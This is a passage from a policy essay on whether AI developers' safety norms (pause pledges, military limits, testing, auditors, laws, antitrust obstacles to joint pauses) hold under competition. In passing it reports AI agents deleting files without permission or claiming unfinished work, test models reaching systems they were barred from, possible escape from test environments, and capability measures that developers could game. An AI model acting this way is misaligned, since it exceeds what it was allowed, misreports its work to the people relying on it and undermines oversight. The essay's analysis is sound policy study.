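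OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A second incident involving another company's systems could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Like the owner of a nuclear reactor, OpenAI would have suffered some of the damage itself. It said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, but the incident made the danger much easier to see. A warning about a harm that had never happened, such as an engineered pandemic, would better test whether OpenAI would pause for other people's sake. OpenAI also showed restraint in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, but both cases come from the same two months.

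### Limits on military use

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, in an announcement that mentioned global competition for leadership in AI. OpenAI had removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defence agencies that November. By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all moved from banning military applications to seeking defence work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

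Competition was only one possible reason for AI companies to change their rules on military use. War in Ukraine and rivalry with China had persuaded some executives that democracies needed military AI, so their companies may have changed the rules out of conviction rather than under pressure. But the Pentagon was also a large customer, and rivals were willing to serve it. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

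Anthropic kept its bans on the military using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

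OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, which seems to fit the replacement argument, but it said its contract ruled out the same two uses. Critics said the terms relied too heavily on existing law, and within days OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have affected what OpenAI agreed to, although the public can't see how either company's limits work in classified settings.

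Anthropic could have afforded to lose the contract alone. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that was about 1.4 percent of the $14 billion a year that Anthropic was then taking in. The supply-chain label threatened far more, because defence contractors might have to stop using Claude too. Anthropic's executives told a court that the government's measures could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026, though they had a reason to stress the damage because they wanted the judge to block the measures. Sales to other customers grew so fast that by April the company was taking in more than $30 billion a year.

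On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the right to free speech. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, and neither required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic if it disliked the company's terms.

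Anthropic's two limits come closer than any other AI norm here to passing all three tests. The company lost a customer by keeping them, rivals were free to take its place, and it still kept them after it was penalised. But it was growing fast enough to absorb the loss, and a court removed part of the punishment. The limits are also narrow, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute still criticised what they called Anthropic's "questionable military engagements".

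### Testing and publishing results

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have outsiders test their models before release, protect their models from theft and publish reports on what new models could do. Nine more companies signed later.

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on how well their public record matched these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was about 50 percent. The companies did worst on protecting models from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that outsiders had no way to check whether the company was keeping its promise. It doesn't prove that the company had poor security, because the study could count only public disclosures and a company might have good reason to keep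 security details secret.

Competition to release models quickly seems to have affected both safety testing and the publication of safety reports. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave testers only days to examine a new model, whereas some had months to examine GPT-4 in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly, while OpenAI said that automation had made testing faster. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a safety report, explaining that the model was still experimental. The following month OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. Neither company renounced its promise, but each relied on a definition that excluded the model it was releasing.

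The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has compared developers' safety practices since 2024. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

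Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and OpenAI led on risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and all three continued to compete for customers. The lowest grades were for preparing to prevent an AI catastrophe, where no company scored above C–.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some had made the promise conditional on competitors' actions. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

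Readers can easily check the finding about written promises against the companies' documents. The grades are more subjective, because each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay. Its finding that pledges had weakened is still correct, but both companies later acted more cautiously than one would expect from their weaker pledges.

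The practice of publishing safety frameworks has held up better than most of the commitments in them. By March 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic in adopting a framework, and several governments had begun to require them. A company loses far less by writing a framework than by delaying a model, and it can rewrite the framework when a promise becomes inconvenient.

| Norm | What happened | Result by December 2026 |
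|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Twelve companies did so, and some laws now require it | Held, at little cost |
| Protect models against use in chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | Stricter safeguards in place since May 2025 | Held, after a change to the security standard |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready (Anthropic) | Promise removed in February 2026, voluntary delay in November | Dropped as a promise |
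| Strengthen safeguards at the Critical level (OpenAI) | Partial pause and costly monitoring in August 2026 | Held, for a few months so far |
| Refuse military work | Four leading developers reversed their bans | Dropped |
| Refuse mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic) | Kept despite the loss of government business | Held |
| Test thoroughly and publish results at release | Shorter tests, late or missing reports | Bent |

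## Testing the mechanisms on AI: customers, owners, peers and auditors

Anthropic could afford to keep its limits on military use because its sales to other customers were growing so fast, but those customers were not necessarily paying for the limits. The limits could survive a bad year if customers value them enough to pay for them, but may not if Anthropic is funding them out of rapid growth.

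### What business customers pay for

Kosher certification lasts because shoppers recognise it, many will pay for it, and a few check it closely. Business customers can judge some kinds of AI safety for themselves. If a company's AI assistant deletes files without permission or claims to have done work it hasn't, the company will soon notice and may switch to another supplier.

Customers can't see how well a developer protects its models from theft, or how much help a model would give someone making a biological weapon. Most of the harm from a stolen model or a biological attack would also fall on other people. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. It prevents $100 million of expected damage a year, twice its cost. But a customer who would bear a millionth of the damage gains only $100 a year from it.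 Even if 100,000 such customers each paid the full $100, they would cover only a fifth of the cost, and each could leave the others to pay.

Some customers prefer fewer safeguards. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) links to a report that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used a Chinese model to fight off an automated cyberattack because the guardrails on American models got in the way. Hugging Face had a good reason, unlike a driver looking for a lax emissions test, but strict developers lose business whatever the customer's reason. They can reduce the loss by exempting trusted users, as Anthropic does with its filters against misuse. Most customers never ask about dangerous pathogens, so those filters probably drive few of them away. That may be why the norm of filtering for misuse has lasted longer than the promise to pause.

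### Owners who can't be outvoted

The Cathy family can close Chick-fil-A on Sundays because no outside shareholder can overrule them. Anthropic described a more elaborate arrangement when it filed to go public in October 2026. According to Fortune's account of the filing, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven founders have a holding company whose single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

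Public shareholders therefore can't vote out the directors for delaying a model. But the people in control still have to want the delay. Meta weakened its safety promises too, even though Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through shares with extra votes. Anthropic's trust already existed when the company dropped its promise to pause. Under the current policy, Anthropic must consult the trust on changes, but the board approves them.

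The trust has more power when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report, whereas normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. This argument therefore needs approval from people who don't directly own shares, though they may still find it convincing.

Legal control can also fail when a company depends on others for money and staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

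Developers still need a lot of outside money, mainly for computing power. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. A profitable restaurant chain can pay for a day of rest out of its earnings, but a company that loses money has to persuade investors to pay for its precautions. Even investors without votes can refuse to buy more shares. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has far more money to spare, with profits of more than $100 billion a year, yet Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety report.

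### Staff who care about safety

Strict churches keep out free riders by demanding sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol. Frontier AI developers pay very well, so they also attract people who care little about safety. Developers can look for commitment to safety in interviews, but they have no test for it as simple as checking whether someone drinks.

Safety-minded employees who change companies may strengthen the norm at the new company and weaken it at the old one. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI lost an influential critic and broke up his team. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, giving it another committed researcher.

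The revolt over Altman's dismissal shows that employees have a lot of bargaining power when they act together, but not that they will use it for safety. Many owned shares and expected to sell some soon, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty to Altman.

Employees also need to know what their company is doing. Anthropic lets them report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But in July 2026 it stopped promising to show the complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must still see them, and the rest get a version with minimal cuts.

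This bargaining power may not last. Anthropic reserves its strictest promises for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have dramatically accelerated AI progress. In the first case, threatening to resign would be much less effective for those employees just as the danger became greatest.

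### Whether one developer's accident hurts the others

In June 2026 the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Anthropic's trouble therefore made OpenAI more cautious, but OpenAI could protect itself by changing its own launch, without policing Anthropic.

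Smaller accidents may even help competitors. Few Americans could tell one chemical company from another in the 1980s, but AI customers choose between Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini by name. If one has an accident, its customers can move to the others. After a catastrophe, however, governments might restrict every developer.

Ordinary liability doesn't create shared exposure, because courts make the responsible company pay. American reactor owners have to help pay for one another's worst accidents, but AI developers have no comparable duty. Insurers also have too little at stake to play the role of the utilities' mutual insurer. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3 percent of a $100 billion disaster.

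### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with three conditional commitments, set out in Appendix A of its policy. The first two apply only to highly capable models.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
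| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

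Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to delay when it has no clear lead and at least one close competitor is careless, though it could still choose to pause. Competitive pressure is strongest in that situation, which may also be the most likely one because the leading developers are so close together.

The first two commitments also require knowledge that competitors have reasons to hide. To know that it is in the lead, Anthropic must know about its competitors' unreleased models. To know that they are all careful, it must be able to judge every company's safeguards. Suppose there are five competitors, all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of finding strong evidence of this for each one. It will find the evidence for all five only about 33 percent of the time. In the other cases the commitment doesn't apply, even though all five are careful.

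If every developer promised only to match the others, they could all keep their promises with either weak or strong safeguards, but reaching strong ones would require one developer to adopt them first and prove it had. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar middle range, in which each firm does what it expects the other to do. Anthropic acknowledges that its commitments depend on developers investing in safety demonstrations that others can understand.

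The third commitment needs the least trust, because Anthropic only has to see one good safeguard and be able to copy it. It is also the easiest to keep, since it covers only safeguards that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, with developers having to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh if developers would stop at each limit until they had the safeguards, but reasonable if they can move a limit whenever they approach it.

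OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and it falls as the model's predictions improve. Developers measure this loss before reinforcement learning.

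Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the process. He admitted that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Four days after the OpenAI leaders' proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Sharing these figures is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping at a limit, but competitors need some information of this kind before they can trust one another to stop.

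Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new pace, OpenAI would take about seven weeks to reach a limit that would have taken a year to reach at the old pace. Developers would therefore have to build safeguards very quickly or pause for a long time.

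Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

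Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. New York garages did something similar when they erased a car's fault codes before an emissions test. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the test without access to both the code and the models, whereas an assay office can test the same piece of silver again a century later.

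Even an honest measurement could push developers towards riskier training. If they can't improve pretraining, they will probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Gan's model predicts the same kind of shift, in which developers compete harder on whatever a rule doesn't restrict.

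Kaplan also wants developers to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures reflect the dangers more directly, but companies would have more room to disagree about the results.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body of outside testers in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* in July 2026. He modeled it on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator. Developers would mostly fund the body, and the federal government would oversee it. At first, developers would voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release so that the body could test them for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.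 The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

Kahn reports support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and polite interest from Altman and Elon Musk. He also describes FINRA's weaknesses. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. FINRA labelled no firms in the first year that it could label high-risk firms as "restricted", although a consulting firm found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

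In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding with credit ratings, which the rated companies pay for. The comparison is only partly right, because a borrower can choose between S&P, Moody's and Fitch, whereas a developer could not take its model to a more lenient standards body if there were only one. The NASD, FINRA's predecessor, is a closer comparison. Its members had no rival body to turn to, but large dealers influenced its committees and it tolerated their wide spreads. Hassabis told Axios that he wants independent members to hold a majority on the board, which would help.

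Nguyen and her co-authors would go further and keep industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. They would also tie the developers' funding to guaranteed access, including to models that a company uses only internally. Without guaranteed access, a developer could stop cooperating after a bad result. A test before release would come too late to prevent an accident inside the company, such as a model breaking out of a test environment.

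Expulsion would mean little while the scheme was voluntary, because an expelled developer could keep selling its models. Hassabis expects companies to value the prestige of belonging, but brokers follow FINRA's rules because they can't deal with the public unless they are members. The scientist Yoshua Bengio therefore asked for a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. Hassabis had hoped the body would be working by the end of 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing such a body in mid-September.

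Musk suggested that month that developers test one another's models before release. Utilities inspect one another's nuclear plants, but they seldom compete for the same customers. An AI developer testing a competitor's model could learn the competitor's secrets or exaggerate a fault to delay the model's release. Two developers that regularly test each other's models might also tacitly agree to be lenient.

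### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had reached systems they were not supposed to reach. The accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

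In December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to check that models are safe | December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
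| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance | January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but the companies set no date by which the auditor must finish. The minimum standards are internal, so an auditor might only check a company against its own rules. Responsible Care had the same weakness after 2005, when auditors checked chemical companies' management systems, with no detectable effect on emissions.

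Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor, so the comparison with credit ratings fits the accord better than Hassabis's plan. An auditor that wants to keep a client, or win the next one, has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy has stricter rules for reviewers of its risk reports. They cannot have a financial stake in the company, they should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

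Few people have the skills to audit AI models, and many of them already work with the developers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has announced a pilot with OpenAI as a step towards placing evaluators inside the company. Apollo's paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. This cooperation helps evaluators understand the models and isn't evidence of bias, but it makes fully independent auditors hard to find.

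An honest auditor still needs someone to act on a bad report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. INPO could take its criticisms to a utility's directors, its insurer and a regulator with the power to close the plant. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. A developer that ignored the auditor would break no law, and expelling it from the accord would only release it from its promises.

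The accord's six signers do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also build AI models, or any Chinese developer. In July the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A signer that delays a model because of a bad audit could therefore lose customers to a company that never agreed to an audit.

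## Testing the mechanisms on AI: law, licensing and international rivalry

A developer that refuses to sign an accord still has to obey the law wherever it sells. Laws on frontier AI are already in force in California and the European Union, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. A common rule removes a careless competitor's advantage only for the conduct it covers, and these laws mostly cover publishing and reporting.

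### What the laws require

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

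The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

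The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| Rule | Publish and report | Hold back a dangerous model |
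|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Framework, model reports, incidents | Only if the developer's own framework requires it |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | No separate duty |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Much the same, plus audits from 2028 | No separate duty |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments and incidents, mostly to regulators | The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
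| EU code of practice | Framework and model reports, sent to regulators | Signatories go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable, by criteria they write themselves |

SB 53 lets California fine developers that break their own safety frameworks, which makes voluntary promises enforceable. But it also gives developers a reason to write weaker frameworks, because they can't be fined for breaking a promise they never made. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

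The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI takes in that much in about 13 minutes. The EU's maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for OpenAI would be about $1.2 billion. Suppose a developer of that size could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month before its framework allows, and regulators have an even chance of catching it:

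California: 0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million, far less than $100 million. EU: 0.5 × $1.2 billion = $600 million, far more.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because California might count several violations, and European regulators rarely impose the maximum. Lawsuits and bad publicity would add to the cost in both places. A $1 million fine may be enough to make companies publish a report, since writing one is cheap, but it is far too small to make them delay a valuable model.

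### Approval before release

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes compulsory outside tests for models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If a model failed, the American government could block its release or reverse it, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The proposal applies entry control to each new model above the threshold rather than to companies.

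The other leading developers have proposed gentler versions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts Amodei's plan with Hassabis's standards body and Altman's proposed US-led international forum. Altman's forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

A compulsory test does little if a developer can ignore the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each model but could not block it. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a short-staffed agency would let models through unexamined. CAISI should be easier to staff than Britain's first factory inspectorate was, because there are only about five frontier developers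 by the institute's count.

A government that can block models could also use that power against its critics, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests. Amodei therefore wants to limit the power to the four dangers he identifies, with protections against political favouritism. But officials already block models without such limits. The Institute for Law & AI complains that the government restricted one model using improvised powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process.

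Fixed rules can also require the wrong precautions. Amodei writes that under Anthropic's own policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort, while the company discovers large dangers the policy didn't cover. Anthropic can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, but Congress may take years to amend a law.

### Whether approval protects the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that the leading developers want regulation to keep competitors out. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said in September 2026 (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI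 development*). David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, compared Amodei's plan to the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues (Fortune 2026).

The history of other industries partly supports these critics. The 1833 Factory Act may have helped large mills at the expense of small ones, and guilds used quality rules to protect their monopolies. A test costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. A $20 million test would cost 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million.

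In a post on X archived by The Code, a defender of Anthropic's position replies that the company wants to slow only the very best models and leave those that are catching up alone. The leaders would then lose business and their challengers would benefit, including developers of freely downloadable models. A rule that slows only the leader would have this effect, but a test that every model above a fixed threshold must pass would not. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover much smaller companies, because the frontier moves so fast.

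Ball proposes regulating companies rather than models. Developers could voluntarily join a private, government-authorised certification body, and in return they would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete for members, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them lowering their standards to attract developers. But competition for customers made New York garages more lenient, so the government would have to watch the certifiers closely.

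Lawmakers could make compulsory tests less of a barrier to small developers by paying for their tests and raising the threshold each year.

### Chips and data centres

Almost every frontier developer depends on the same few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest features on advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A government could let suppliers sell large amounts of computing power only to developers that accept its safety rules. This would be easier to enforce than a rule on software, which is easy to copy, because data centres are hard to hide.

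The suppliers would lose sales by turning customers away, so they would probably do it only if a law required it. Some also compete with their customers. Anthropic, for instance, buys a lot of data centre capacity from Elon Musk's company, which develops its own models and might gain by refusing to supply a competitor.

### When an agreement to wait is illegal

If no law requires developers to wait, they could agree among themselves to do so, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms (the "rule of reason"). But they condemn some agreements without hearing any justification, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could fall into this group, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell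 products.

The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test, and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no company can rely on the others to pause. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal agreement with monitoring and penalties would be the most likely to hold but also the most likely to be illegal, because the monitoring and penalties would help prove that the companies had agreed.

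Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence, since the Supreme Court refused to consider it in the engineers' case. A company that lost could owe three times the damage it caused, and state officials and private plaintiffs could sue even if the federal government chose not to. Just Security reports that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other developers about security problems because the law is too unclear. Legal uncertainty can therefore prevent cooperation that courts would have allowed.

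O'Keefe suggests that professional ethics could offer a way around this problem. If AI engineers had a professional body, its code could forbid members to build unsafe systems. Courts might examine the code more fully if it did not directly affect prices or output and corrected a problem such as customers' ignorance. O'Keefe claims only that this is arguable. But it would be hard to argue that a rule keeping a model off the market had no direct effect on output.

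Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many preferred official guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge their plan. A letter would reassure the companies' lawyers, but it would not stop a private lawsuit or protect the companies abroad. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026).

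### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced an exemption on 23 July 2026. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presents it as a way for American companies to share information about threats and defend themselves against China. But the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would also let competitors agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce certain security risks, including loss of control.

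The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of their action with another purpose was insubstantial. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the danger overall. The notices would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn of the agreement.

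The bill would permit agreements but not enforce them, so a joint pause could collapse as the London drapers' early closing did. Developers would still need a way to detect a breach and a reason not to commit one. Felstead notes that a law requiring developers to stop at specified levels of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup's *S. 5105* (2026)). Senators had also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration has since described the developers' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the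 request a ruse.

### Developers outside the rule

An American law would not bind a Chinese developer that sells only outside the United States. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, though the authorities have concentrated on political content. Models that anyone can download are even harder to control, because users can remove the safeguards cheaply and no regulator can recall every copy. A law could stop cloud companies from hosting an untested model, but people could still run it on their own machines.

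How much a rule helps foreign competitors depends on what it requires. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander guesses that outside audits and location checks for chips would add perhaps 1 percent to developers' costs. A law requiring a 30-day test before every release would delay each American model by 30 days, but the delay would not grow. A law that slowed research itself by 10 percent would put American developers about another 36 days behind every year. The argument that China will overtake America is therefore much weaker against tests than against a long pause that only American companies observe.

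Anthropic supports limits on chip sales to China partly to protect the lead that would allow such delays. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" (computing power). Anthropic also argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America stays ahead. But the limits give China a reason to distrust American safety proposals, and they protect Anthropic's sales. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

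After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. A channel for incidents could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it doesn't slow either side's AI development, so its survival would be weak evidence that the two countries could keep to a limit on development.

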